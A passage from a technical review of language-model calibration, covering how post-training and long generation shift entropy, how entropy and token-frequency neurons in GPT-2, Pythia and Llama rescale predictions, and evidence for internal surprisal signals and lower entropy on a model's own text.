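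For entropy, the stronger property is that the average loss matches the entropy at every level of entropy, so that contexts with an entropy of 2 nats, for example, also have an average loss of 2 nats. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines this property but studies the overall average. The derivation extends to the stronger property if the network can rescale its logits by a different amount at each level of entropy. A component that responds to entropy would be the most direct way to do this, and some neurons that adjust confidence are candidates. But a network would not need such a component if its ordinary computations already gave the right spread of probabilities in every context.

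### After post-training

Rewarding a model for right answers removes the pressure towards calibration. Suppose a model earns 1 for the correct word and 0 for any other, and it accurately assigns a probability of 0.5 to "tea" and 0.25 each to "milk" and "wine". Sampling from these probabilities earns 0.375 on average, but always answering "tea" earns 0.5. The reward therefore pushes the probability of "tea" towards 1 and the entropy towards zero. Log loss would penalize this shift, because the loss grows without limit in the half of cases where another word is correct.

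Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade answers only as right or wrong, so guessing never scores worse than saying "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for errors, which is 9 points for a threshold of 0.9. Under that rule, answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only when the model's chance of being right is above the threshold.

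Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B to separate the effects of different kinds of post-training. The base model and a version trained further on example dialogues, still with log loss, were both fairly well calibrated. The third version was additionally trained on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimisation), and it was significantly miscalibrated. The models therefore lost their calibration when training moved away from log loss, as the derivation would suggest.

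Other work from 2025 and 2026 supports this and suggests further causes. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the base version of Llama 2 was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the wording. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that the separate models used to score answers during reinforcement learning often favour confident responses, whether or not they are correct. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) attributes rising confidence partly to the similarity of the network's internal features. The conversational format also affects confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

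After post-training, entropy tends to underestimate how often the model will be wrong. The network may still have information about its uncertainty, however. Temperature scaling, a common fix, divides all the logits by one number, so it could not help much unless the model's relative confidence across questions were still informative. Output calibration is weak evidence either way about whether the network has an internal uncertainty signal.

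### Over long generations

The derivation takes its averages over contexts from the training text. The equality can fail badly when a model writes a long passage, because the model soon depends on contexts that it produced itself. Braverman and colleagues measured this using perplexity, the exponential of the average loss or entropy, which is roughly the number of equally likely options. GPT-2's perplexity on newspaper articles was 23.7, but by the 700th word of its own text, the entropy of its predictions corresponded to a perplexity of 61.2, an increase from about 3.2 to 4.1 nats per token. Perplexity also rose in three other models. The smallest rise was from 28.1 to 34.7, in a transformer, and the largest was from 58.3 to 93.1, in an LSTM, an older kind of network.

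Entropy still matches surprisal on average in on-policy text, however strange the text becomes. The drift comes from changes in the text. Braverman and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts almost perfectly but has a small chance at each word of switching permanently to random words. Its loss on human text is low, but most of the long passages it generates end in nonsense, where its entropy is at its maximum.

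Larger models still have this problem. Cao and colleagues tested base models from four families, with between 410 million and 72 billion weights, on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming solutions. The models' loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly as the text went on, while the entropy of their own text rose. On articles and stories, the gap between the two barely shrank with model size. It was proportional to size raised to the power of about −0.13 in the newer families and around zero in the older ones. With an exponent of −0.10, reducing the gap tenfold would take ten billion times as much data. The gap shrank faster on code, with exponents of around −0.35 in the newer families.

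They suggest that rare tokens are the cause. In their simplified theory, a model goes off course when it produces something it saw only once in training. If the frequency of the item ranked $i$ is proportional to $1/i^{\alpha}$, the probability of this falls as $m^{1/\alpha - 1}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples. For ordinary text, $\alpha$ is close to 1 and the probability hardly falls. For code, $\alpha$ is about 1.5 and the exponent is −0.33, close to the measured value. They acknowledge that three datasets are too few to establish the connection.

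The standard correction is to sample at a lower temperature, which makes likely tokens likelier. Cao and colleagues found that this brought entropy down towards the loss but raised the loss on human text. Instruction tuning had the same two effects, and in the largest Qwen2.5 models it pushed entropy below the loss. In Llama 3, however, tuning seemed to widen the gap between entropy and loss, though Cao and colleagues suspect they split its text into tokens incorrectly.

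Two other corrections use the model's entropy in a way that should not raise the loss. In one, Braverman and colleagues adjust each candidate token's probability based on the entropy the model would have one step later. A single number, fitted to minimise the loss on real text, sets the strength of the adjustment. In an LSTM, this cut the perplexity of long generated text by almost 20 points. They prove that the correction cannot raise the loss on real text, and that it lowers the loss if there was a mismatch in one-step-ahead entropy. However, they report no measured reduction, and the guaranteed reduction is only about 0.004 nats per token for a mismatch of 1 nat and a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's.

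Cao and colleagues extend the idea to the entropy of the entire remaining text. They prove that this would make entropy match loss without raising the loss, if another model can learn to predict the future entropy accurately. They did not run the procedure because it needs a separate predictor for every position and every candidate token. Both proofs show that a forecast of a model's own uncertainty could in principle help it predict, but in both cases a program outside the network makes and applies the forecast.

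### From calibrated outputs to internal signals

Calibration is a property of a model's outputs, and entropy can be calculated from those outputs even if nothing inside the network represents it. Two networks could produce identical probabilities, and so have identical reliability curves and losses, even if only one of them had an internal signal of its uncertainty. A reliability curve therefore cannot be used to answer the first of the four questions, whether the representation is present.

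One could object that a calibrated distribution is already an estimate of the loss, so no separate component is needed to restate it as a single number. To produce the distribution, the network had to compute how widely to spread its probabilities in each context. The activations that determine this spread contain that information, and later computation could read it. Because the distribution is calibrated, a component that read this information would have an accurate forecast of the loss, which credit assignment could then use.

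This reply weakens the claim that training has nothing to work with. But any component that used entropy would have to estimate it before the distribution was final, and entropy is a complicated function of tens of thousands of logits. Calibration makes such an estimate useful, but it doesn't show that the network computes one.

Nakkiran and colleagues take the reply further, predicting that a model will be calibrated where it can easily forecast its own answers but may not be elsewhere. Suppose a model is 70% confident in its answers to certain questions but right only 60% of the time. To lower its loss, it would have to reduce the probability of every phrasing of its favoured answer, beginning with the first token. It can learn to do that only if it can tell, before writing anything, how likely it is to end up giving that answer. Consistent with this theory, base models that reasoned step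 by step through mathematics problems were poorly calibrated. On one set of school problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but they gave it much less often than that accuracy would justify.

They also tested the prediction by training small add-ons to the weights of five Qwen2.5 base models, with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. Each add-on had to output the distribution of the model's own final answers right after reading the question. Where this worked well, the model also tended to be well calibrated. This is the best evidence in the calibration literature that base models have usable information about their own uncertainty before they answer. It doesn't show that they represent this uncertainty internally, because an add-on changes the network's computations and may create the forecast rather than find it. The theory doesn't show this either. It assumes, without a full proof,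 that training removes every miscalibration that would be easy to learn to correct, and once training has removed a miscalibration, the finished model may no longer need to compute its confidence.

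## Neurons that adjust the model's confidence

Several language models contain neurons in the last MLP whose main effect is to make the prediction more or less confident, although a network can be calibrated without such dedicated components. Stolfo and colleagues worked out how two kinds of these neurons operate. Entropy neurons shrink or enlarge all the logits together, while token-frequency neurons move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. It is much less clear what quantity the activity of these neurons represents and how much they lower the loss.

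### How an entropy neuron works

Two research groups had already noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 with unusually large output weights but little direct effect on the logits. Shahar Katz and Yonatan Belinkov speculated that these neurons added a constant bias to the residual stream. Wes Gurnee and his co-workers found that raising their activations changed the output entropy more than raising those of other neurons, and named them entropy neurons. Training usually includes weight decay, which steadily shrinks every weight unless the gradient counteracts it, so large weights with no function would be surprising. Stolfo and colleagues inferred that the neurons must be useful indirectly.

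They found it in the final normalization. A neuron with activation $a$ and output weights $w$ adds the vector $a\,w$ to the residual stream. Stolfo and colleagues ranked the directions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream by how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to them. Of the 768 directions, it almost ignores the last dozen or so, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively into those. Their output therefore barely reaches the logits directly, but it makes the residual stream vector longer, and the normalization's divisor grows in proportion to that length. If $r$ is the rest of the residual stream, $w$ is at right angles to it, and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, then

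$$\text{logits} \;\propto\; \frac{W_U\, r}{\sqrt{\|r\|^2 + a^2\|w\|^2}}$$

Suppose $r$ has length 3 and produces logits of 2 for "tea", 1 for "milk" and 0 for "wine" when the neuron is inactive. The neuron then adds a vector of length 4 in an ignored direction. The total length becomes $\sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so every logit shrinks to three fifths of its value.

| | "tea" | "milk" | "wine" | Entropy |
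|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, neuron silent | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| Probability, neuron silent | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.83 nats |
| Logit, neuron active | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 | |
| Probability, neuron active | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.99 nats |

The ranking stays the same, but the prediction is less confident. The neuron raises the loss from 0.41 to 0.62 nats if "tea" comes next and lowers it from 2.41 to 1.82 nats if "wine" does. It lowers the average loss only if the original prediction was overconfident enough. If the original probabilities were accurate, the neuron raises the average loss by 0.04 nats. If "tea" follows in only 50% of such contexts, "milk" in 30% and "wine" in 20%, the neuron lowers the average loss by 0.07 nats.

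An entropy neuron can also increase confidence. If other components have already added to the vector in the ignored directions, a neuron that cancels part of that addition makes the vector shorter and the logits larger.

To test the mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues ablated six entropy neurons and 100 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 Small and measured the absolute change in loss on 25,600 tokens of web text. They ablated each neuron in two ways. Both fixed its activation at its average value, and one also kept the normalization's divisor at its original value. Fixing the divisor removed much of the entropy neurons' effect on loss, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for the random neurons.

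The researchers found similar neurons in models from four other families, with up to 7 billion weights. The normalization accounted for about 80% of the neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Microsoft's Phi-2, but only 30–40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. Dropout, which randomly switches off activations during training, may explain the difference. The researchers compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout. The unembedding of the version trained with dropout responded more weakly to its least-used directions, which leaves more room for entropy neurons.

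### Token-frequency neurons

Making all the logits equal is a poor way to express uncertainty. With GPT-2's vocabulary, it would give a loss of 10.8 nats on every token. A model that assigned each token a probability equal to its frequency in the training text would have a much lower average loss, because a few tokens are very common. Stolfo and colleagues found that the output distribution of Pythia 410M, whose training text is public, tends to be closer to these frequencies when its entropy is higher.

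Some neurons in the last layer contribute to this by directly changing each token's logit in proportion to the log of the token's frequency. Adding $c$ times the log frequency to every logit multiplies each token's probability by its frequency to the power $c$, before the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. With $c = 0.1$, if one token is 1,000 times as common as another, the ratio of its probability to the other's doubles. Unlike an overall rescaling of the logits, this can change which token is most likely.

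To identify these neurons, Stolfo and colleagues again ablated each neuron in two ways, this time restoring the logits' original component along the log-frequency direction in one of them. For the clearest examples in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B, restoring that component removed about 60% of the neuron's effect on the loss.

Stolfo and colleagues looked especially closely at neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M. When active, it lowers the model's confidence and brings the output closer to tokens' overall frequencies. Unexpectedly, it does this by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. They conclude that the model is otherwise biased towards common tokens, giving them more probability than their frequencies justify.

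### Repeated text

The most influential entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small is number 2378 in the last layer. Stolfo and colleagues tested its effect on individual tokens by resetting its activation to its average whenever it rose above that level. This slightly lowered the loss on tokens the model had predicted well, but raised it on tokens where the model had been confidently wrong. In one web page, for example, the model read "Mes" and wrongly predicted "otherapy" with high confidence. The neuron was active there and reduced the loss. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B had the same effects.

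Stolfo and colleagues then studied repeated text, where confidence is usually justified. Transformers contain attention heads, called induction heads, that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The researchers took passages of 100 tokens and repeated each one. On the second copy, GPT-2 Small's loss and entropy fell sharply, while neuron 2378 became more active. Clipping the neuron's activation to its average on the first copy reduced the entropy by up to 70%, so the neuron normally reduces the confidence that copying produces. Clipping two of the other entropy neurons slightly raised the entropy, which suggests that these neurons make the model more confident. In 1,000 natural passages with a repeated phrase of six tokens, clipping neuron 2378 reduced the entropy by up to 20%.

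The neuron's activity depends on the induction heads. Its average activation on repeated text was about 9, but fell to about 4 when the researchers disabled the most important head by forcing its attention onto the first token of the sequence. It fell only to about 8 when they instead replaced the head's output with its average over repeated text, which removes any information about the specific token to be copied. Much of the activation therefore appears to come from a general signal that the text is repeating. That signal alone is not enough to activate the neuron, because adding the same average output during the first copy had little effect. The head's direct contribution to the neuron is also often negative, so components in between must convert the signal.

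Another entropy neuron, number 2870, is strongly active only on the first few tokens of a repetition. Lower confidence makes sense there because, after a text has mentioned "Mr. Smith", a later "Mr." may introduce someone else.

Token-frequency neurons also respond to repetition. Neuron 417 in Pythia 410M lowers the model's confidence on ordinary text, but clipping it raised the entropy on repeated text, which suggests that it makes the model more confident there. One plausible explanation is that suppressing common tokens lowers confidence when the model relies on them too much, but raises it when the model can copy the next token, because the common tokens were competing with that token. Whatever the reason, the neuron's activation does not have a fixed effect on confidence.

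### Effects on entropy and on loss

Stolfo and colleagues write that these neurons improve the model's performance, but their averages of absolute changes in loss cannot establish this because they don't distinguish increases from decreases. Their results for individual tokens show that the neurons raise loss slightly on many correct predictions and lower it by larger amounts on fewer wrong ones, but they don't report the total change.

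The best evidence on the total effect of entropy neurons comes from *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues fixed the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium at their average activations and measured the effect on 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. Entropy fell by just over 3% (roughly 0.09 nats), while the loss changed by only 0.1% (roughly 0.0025 nats). They write that ablating each of the three neurons increased the loss, although their chart plots only the absolute size of the changes.

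Such a small effect on the loss is what one would expect even if the neurons were doing useful work. Suppose a prediction is calibrated and an ablation multiplies its logits by $1 + \delta$. If $V$ is the variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities, then for small $\delta$

$$\text{fall in entropy} \approx V\delta, \qquad \text{rise in expected loss} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}V\delta^2$$

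The rise in loss is smaller by a factor of $\delta/2$, because the loss is lowest when the prediction is calibrated and changes little near that point. If the ablation had the same effect in every context, the ratio in GPT-2 Medium would correspond to logits 6 or 7% too large. The result is therefore compatible with neurons that set confidence almost perfectly, but it also means that doing so lowers the model's loss very little.

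The experiment suggests that the trained model predicts slightly worse when these neurons cannot respond to context. It does not measure what their average activity contributes, because fixing a neuron at its average leaves that activity in place. The rest of the network also developed alongside these neurons and may depend on them, so a model trained without them from the start might have predicted just as well.

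### Models without normalization

If entropy neurons act mainly through the final normalization, replacing it with a fixed scaling should disable them. Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant in every normalization layer of the four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion weights. They changed one layer at a time and trained the model briefly after each change so that it could adapt. For comparison, they gave ordinary copies of the models the same amount of extra training.

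The same three neurons in GPT-2 Medium still had large output weights and little direct effect on the logits, but ablating them no longer changed the entropy or the loss. This confirms the mechanism with a method quite different from holding the divisor fixed. The model also became overconfident, as its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats and its calibration error rose from about 0.02 to 0.034.

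However, the disabled neurons explain little of the damage from removing normalization. Baroni and colleagues ablated the three strongest entropy neurons in the comparison copy of GPT-2 Small, which still had normalization. Its entropy fell to about 2.785 nats, the same as in the model without normalization, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06 nats, compared with 0.064 before the ablation. The rest of the damage may come from how attention and the MLPs handle inputs of varying size.

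The results for GPT-2 XL, the largest model, also suggest that a network can learn to set its confidence almost as well without entropy neurons. Removing normalization raised its calibration error only from 0.022 to 0.025, and its average entropy was slightly higher than that of the comparison copy.

### Conflicts between memory and context

Induction heads activate some entropy neurons, so entropy neurons might restrain copying in general. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with prompts that contradict what a model has learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". A model can answer from the context ("Italy"), from memory ("France"), or with something else. The researchers fixed the entropy neurons in five models at their average activations and counted how often the type of answer changed. For comparison, they did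 the same with 100 random sets of other neurons from the last layer.

The type of answer changed in only 0.1% to 1.0% of cases. This was still more than with at least 90% of the random sets in every model, and with 98% or 99% of them in three. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. The individual transitions support this only in part:

| Model | Any change | From another answer to context (random neurons) | From memory to context (random neurons) |
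|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

In four of the models, the ablation mostly affected answers that had come from neither memory nor the context, and changed some of them to answers from the context. Phi-1.5 and Mistral were the only models in which it switched answers from memory to context more often than ablating random neurons did. The result also depends on the replacement value. Replacing each neuron's activation with its median instead of its average reduced the share of changed answers in Llama 3 to 0.1%, which exceeded the share for only 84% of the random sets.

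Another problem is that the models always gave their most likely token, which rescaling the logits cannot change. The neurons are in the last layer, so they can affect the answer only through the normalization or through their small direct effects on individual logits. Llama's normalization adds no offset, so every change in its answers must have come from the direct effects. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how entropy neurons adjust confidence, but it does show that they do more than rescale the logits.

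Tighidet and colleagues also found that the candidates in Llama 3 8B have small output weights compared with other neurons. This weakens the argument from weight decay, at least for that model, because small weights need no special explanation.

### Before and after post-training

Post-trained models are often overconfident, and changes to their entropy neurons could be a cause. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for such changes in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. From the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest output weights, they picked the ten whose direct effects varied least across token logits. In each of five comparisons, the base model and its post-trained version shared eight to ten of these neurons. A measure combining weight size with the evenness of the direct effects typically differed by less than 1% between the two versions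 for the shared neurons.

Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain the differences in confidence. Their evidence makes it unlikely that post-training creates a new set of these neurons or substantially changes the direction of their output weights. But they compared only weights, and a neuron's effect also depends on how active it is. After post-training, earlier layers could activate the same neuron more or less strongly, which would change the model's confidence even if the neuron's output weights stayed the same.

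The GPT-2 experiments show that entropy neurons' weights don't reliably indicate their effect. In the models without normalization, the neurons' weights looked normal, but the neurons had no effect. In the comparison copy of GPT-2 Medium, which kept its normalization, 500 steps of extra training on ordinary web text considerably weakened their effect. Testing whether these neurons explain the difference in confidence between a base model and its post-trained version would require recording their activations in both models on the same text, then exchanging them to see whether the difference shrinks.

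The largest models in these studies have 8 billion weights. Much larger models may adjust their confidence differently, especially since the role of normalization varies widely even among small ones.

### What the neurons represent

The training signal an entropy neuron receives has a simple form. As in the derivation for calibration, if a change multiplies all the logits by $s$, the slope of the loss is the difference between the loss and the entropy $H$. For a neuron that acts only by rescaling, this means that on each token

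$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial \ln s}{\partial a}\,\big(\text{loss} - H\big)$$

If the neuron shrinks the logits when active, the first factor is negative. Training then pushes its activation up where the loss is higher than the entropy and down where it is lower. Over many texts, the neuron should come to respond to whatever predicts the model's overconfidence. The training program computes the comparison between loss and entropy, so credit assignment can produce a signal of overconfidence even if the network had none before.

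After training, the neuron could represent an estimate of likely error drawn from many kinds of evidence, or it could adjust confidence in response to a few features of the text, such as repetition, that happened to accompany overconfidence in training. Either would lower the loss on text similar to the training data, and an ordinary ablation would not distinguish between them.

In the experiments on repeated text, neuron 2378 is more active on the second copy of a passage, where the loss is much lower, so its activation cannot simply be an estimate of the coming loss. At most, it estimates how far the loss would exceed the entropy if the neuron had no effect. The neuron also responds strongly to a general signal of repetition with the details of the copied token removed, which fits the volume control interpretation better. But the researchers did not test whether it also responds to other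 sources of error in proportion to their size, as an estimate of error should.

A direct test would hold the neuron at its average value and measure the gap between loss and entropy on each kind of text. Holding it fixed matters because in the intact model the neuron should already have removed the part of the gap it can predict. Experimenters could then compare repeated passages that usually continue as before with others that often break off. A neuron that estimates error should give a higher estimate for the less reliable passages, provided the context contains some clue to the difference, whereas one that detects repetition would respond equally to both.

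Another test would keep the same repetitive text but make the model much more likely to be wrong, for example by altering an induction head so that it confidently copies the wrong token. If the neuron became more active under this and other kinds of damage, the increase would be hard to explain as a response to the text alone. A negative result would be less informative, since the network might never have learned to detect that kind of damage.

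Even given a positive result, these neurons would be poorly placed to support loss-seeking, because they are in the last layer and the rest of the network cannot use their activations to compare possible outputs or plan later ones. The signals that drive these neurons come from lower layers, so later layers can use those signals too. If a model has an estimate of its own error that could influence its choices, the estimate must be in those lower layers.

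## Internal signals of surprise at the text just read

A record of surprisal, the loss on the token the model has just read, is the best candidate for an estimate of error in the lower layers. G. and Lindsey found activations that vary with surprisal about a quarter of the way up Llama-3.1-70B, and altering them changed how confident the model was in its next prediction. This is the most direct evidence that a language model represents its realised loss, although it doesn't show that the representation improves the model's predictions.

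### Sorting activations by surprisal

Let $S_t$ be the surprisal of token $t$ and $H_t$ the entropy of the prediction made just before it. G. and Lindsey, who call surprisal "surprise", computed both at every position, along with six related quantities such as running averages and the excess surprisal $S_t - H_t$. For each quantity, they sorted the positions by its value, divided them into bins of equal size, and averaged the activations in each bin.

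Averaging the activations in each bin cancels most of what its positions do not share, such as their topic. At layer 21 of 80, the averages formed an orderly curve from low surprisal to high, whereas they would lie close together in no particular order if the activations had nothing to do with surprisal. Each of the other quantities also had its own curve. This was true of the base and post-trained models reading the same web text, and of the post-trained model reading its own replies. In the base model, the curves kept roughly the same shape from about layer 10 to layer 60.

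An orderly curve does not show that the model computes surprisal. Rare words have high surprisal in almost any context, so sorting tokens by surprisal also sorts them roughly by rarity, and every network has to represent which token it has just read. Separating the two would require comparing the same token in contexts where the model assigned it high and low probability. Layer 21 is also early for the network to compare the new token with its prediction, which would still be far from finished.

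The curves for the model's own replies point in different directions from the curves for web text. G. and Lindsey compared bins with the same value in nats using cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. When the base and post-trained models read the same web text, the similarity at layer 21 was between 0.33 and 0.74 for seven of the eight quantities, so post-training had largely preserved these representations. When the post-trained model read its own replies, the similarity to the base model was slightly negative for all eight.

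That comparison changes the model, the format and the author of the text at once. As a control, G. and Lindsey kept the post-trained model and the chat format but replaced the assistant's replies with ones written by Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, a much smaller model. The directions still differed almost as much, which suggests that authorship matters most. But tokens with a surprisal of 2 nats in Llama's own replies may be of a different sort from tokens with the same surprisal in Qwen's, which would also make the averages differ.

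It is less clear how much of the curves' shape stays the same when their direction changes. On a measure of shape that ignores rotation and runs from 0 to 1, the main text reports values of 0.2 to 0.5, while an appendix reports at least 0.79 for six of the eight quantities at layer 21. In either case, a probe for surprisal that works on web text may fail on a model's own replies.

### Reading past log-probabilities with a probe

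Better evidence that base models retain information about their past loss comes from a study of grammar. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, wanted to know whether models distinguish ungrammatical sentences from merely improbable ones. As part of this, they fitted linear probes to predict the average log-probability of the sentence so far:

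$$\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

This is the negative of the average surprisal up to token $t$, so it tracks the model's average loss on the sentence so far. The probes use a single middle layer, between layers 8 and 18 depending on the model. Wang and colleagues fitted them to sentences from newspapers and novels, then evaluated them on sentences that linguists use to test grammar, many of which are ungrammatical.

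In six base models with 1 to 9 billion weights, the probes explained 55% to 73% of the variance in this average, or 51% to 68% when they used only the last token of each sentence. These are good results for a linear probe on an unfamiliar kind of text. Wang and colleagues also added the true log-probability to the inputs of their grammar probe. This did not consistently improve the probe, as one would expect if the activations already contained the useful part of the log-probability.

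The running average is a less precise target than surprisal itself, since the latest token makes up only a tenth of it after ten tokens. A probe could also predict much of the average from word rarity or sentence length. Wang and colleagues did not alter the activations to see whether the models use the information. G. and Lindsey did test use, but their test of decoding is looser than the grammar study's.

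### How one token changes the next prediction

G. and Lindsey expected that an unsurprising token would make the model more confident about what follows and a surprising one less confident. To test this, they took a fixed context, appended one token chosen from a particular rank in the model's prediction, and measured the entropy $H'$ of the prediction after it. They repeated this for 20 ranks, from the most likely token to plausible but unexpected ones, in 20 chat prompts and 50 passages of web text. The relative change in entropy was roughly a linear function of the relative excess surprisal:

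$$\frac{H' - H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{S - H}{H} + \beta$$

Here $a$ is the sensitivity to surprisal and $\beta$ is the change in entropy when a token is exactly as surprising as expected. In the "tea" example, $H$ was 1.04 nats. With illustrative values of $a = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0$, the next entropy falls by 0.17 nats after "tea", because its surprisal is 0.35 nats below the entropy, and rises by 0.17 nats after "milk" or "wine". With $\beta = -0.2$, it would fall in both cases, by 0.37 nats after "tea" and 0.03 nats after "milk" or "wine".

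The sensitivity was similar for the base model on web text, the post-trained model on web text, and the post-trained model in chat. $\beta$ was near zero in the first two cases but strongly negative in chat. Post-training therefore seems to have left the response to surprisal mostly unchanged and added a steady fall in entropy during the assistant's replies. This interpretation is complicated by the fact that the chat measurements all came from the start of a reply, where the first word often determines what kind of answer will follow.

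Two other features of this experiment weaken it as evidence of an internal signal, because a model with no record of its surprisal could show the same pattern. Both sides of the equation are divided by $H$, so low-entropy contexts tend to produce large values on both sides even if surprisal has no effect. An unexpected word also changes what the text is about, and may leave more ways to continue it.

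The equation predicts how entropy changes over longer texts. When a model samples from its unaltered distribution, the average surprisal equals the entropy, so with $\beta = 0$ the entropy should stay about level. Sampling at a lower temperature favours likely tokens, so average surprisal falls below the entropy of the unaltered distribution, and entropy should drift down. G. and Lindsey found both patterns when the base model continued web text, and an upward drift at high temperature.

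This may explain why two other studies appear to conflict. Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises as base models generate text, while Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, found that it usually falls. Cao and colleagues sampled from the full distribution, but Yang and colleagues sampled only from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, which removes most of the surprising tokens. The linear equation would still not account for the rise Cao and colleagues saw.

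Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of unexpected text directly by replacing the beginning of a model's output with an equally long run of random tokens and letting the model continue. Entropy jumped at the replacement and then declined as the model wrote more, in both base and post-trained models. In another test, a model working through a plan received a message that part of the plan had become impossible. Its entropy was higher than after a message that all was going as expected, though the difference was smaller in heavily post-trained models. They do not claim to know the mechanism. Random tokens, for instance, would make any predictor less certain because they give no information about what comes next.

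### Steering along the surprisal curve

To test whether the internal signal itself has an effect, G. and Lindsey changed it while leaving the text alone, by steering along their curves. They shifted each activation by $\alpha$ times the difference between the average for a chosen surprisal bin and the average over all bins, then measured the entropy of the resulting prediction. Steering towards low-surprisal bins lowered the entropy, and steering towards high-surprisal bins raised it. This happened at several levels of starting entropy, whether the averages came from the post-trained model's own replies or from the base model's activations on web text.

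| | Surprisal curve | Entropy curve |
|---|---|---|
| Layers changed | 0 to 39 | 4 to 20 |
| Strength $\alpha$ | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Contexts | 10 for each level of starting entropy | 8 chat, 8 web text |
| Effect on output entropy | About as large as the change in target surprisal | 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text, over targets from 0 to 0.93 nats |

If the entropy curve controlled output entropy, raising the target by 1 nat should raise output entropy by about 1 nat. The fitted slopes were 0.011 in chat and 0.035 on web text. G. and Lindsey conclude that output entropy depends substantially on the surprisal representation and hardly at all on the entropy representation they identified.

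However, the two tests differ in more than the curve. The surprisal test used a third of the steering strength but changed more than twice as many layers and continued much further up the network. In the entropy test, the untouched layers after layer 20 could have recomputed the entropy from other information and undone the steering. Using the same layers for both curves would show whether this difference matters.

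G. and Lindsey also don't report a control that steers with random directions of the same size. Strong steering can disrupt a network, which often makes it less certain. Disruption alone would not easily explain why the effect reverses when the target is low surprisal, so the result probably depends on the direction. But the steering began in the very first layers, before the network could do much to compare a token with its context, so the averages there must mostly reflect how common the tokens are. The steering may therefore have partly signaled that the last word was rare, which could itself make the model less confident.

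A cleaner test would build the directions from pairs of contexts that end in the same token, expected in one and unexpected in the other, and apply them only in layers where a probe can distinguish the two cases. The evidence so far favours a surprisal signal that influences the next prediction, but it does not rule out a combination of word rarity and context that only correlates with surprisal. It is also not known which components respond to the signal, though entropy neurons are an obvious possibility.

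### Entropy on a model's own text

G. and Lindsey originally set out to test whether models respond differently to text they wrote themselves. They had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same 20 questions from itself and four other post-trained models. Its entropy was clearly lowest on its own answers. The difference was largest when the answers appeared as the assistant's turn, but it remained when they appeared as a user's message or with no chat format. To check that Llama's answers were not just easier to predict, they had five models each read their own and one another's text. Each model's entropy was lowest on its own text.

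The reported entropy is three to four times lower on on-policy text. The gap is much larger between Llama's own chat replies, with a median of 0.02 nats, and web text, with a median of 1.74 nats, but part of that gap arises because the replies are tidy answers to simple questions and web text is more varied.

The effect grew with model size. It was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion weights, and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion. Its development during training was visible in OLMo-3 32B, whose developers have released the model at several stages:

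| Stage of training | Entropy on the model's own text, compared with other models' text |
|---|---|
| Base model | No clear difference |
| After training on example dialogues | Lower in the assistant's turn, higher in the other two formats |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | Lower in all three formats |
| After reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | Lower still, especially outside the assistant's turn |

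The middle two training stages use fixed datasets, so a model can acquire this response to its own output without training on that output. G. and Lindsey suggest a feedback loop in which post-training makes the model more confident when it is in the assistant's role, so more of its tokens are unsurprising. The mechanism it inherited from the base model would then increase its confidence further.

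Entropy also depended on the role the model played. When Llama was told to write as one of eight characters and read as the same or a different one, entropy was lower if the characters matched, and lowest if both were the default assistant. This pattern was much weaker in the base model.

The evidence that base models lack the effect comes mainly from the OLMo-3 comparison. In the Llama tests, the base model read the post-trained model's answers instead of its own, so those tests could not show whether it responds to text it wrote itself. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) provides separate evidence of a similar difference. The post-trained Llama 3 8B model could reliably tell its own writing from a person's, but the base model could not.

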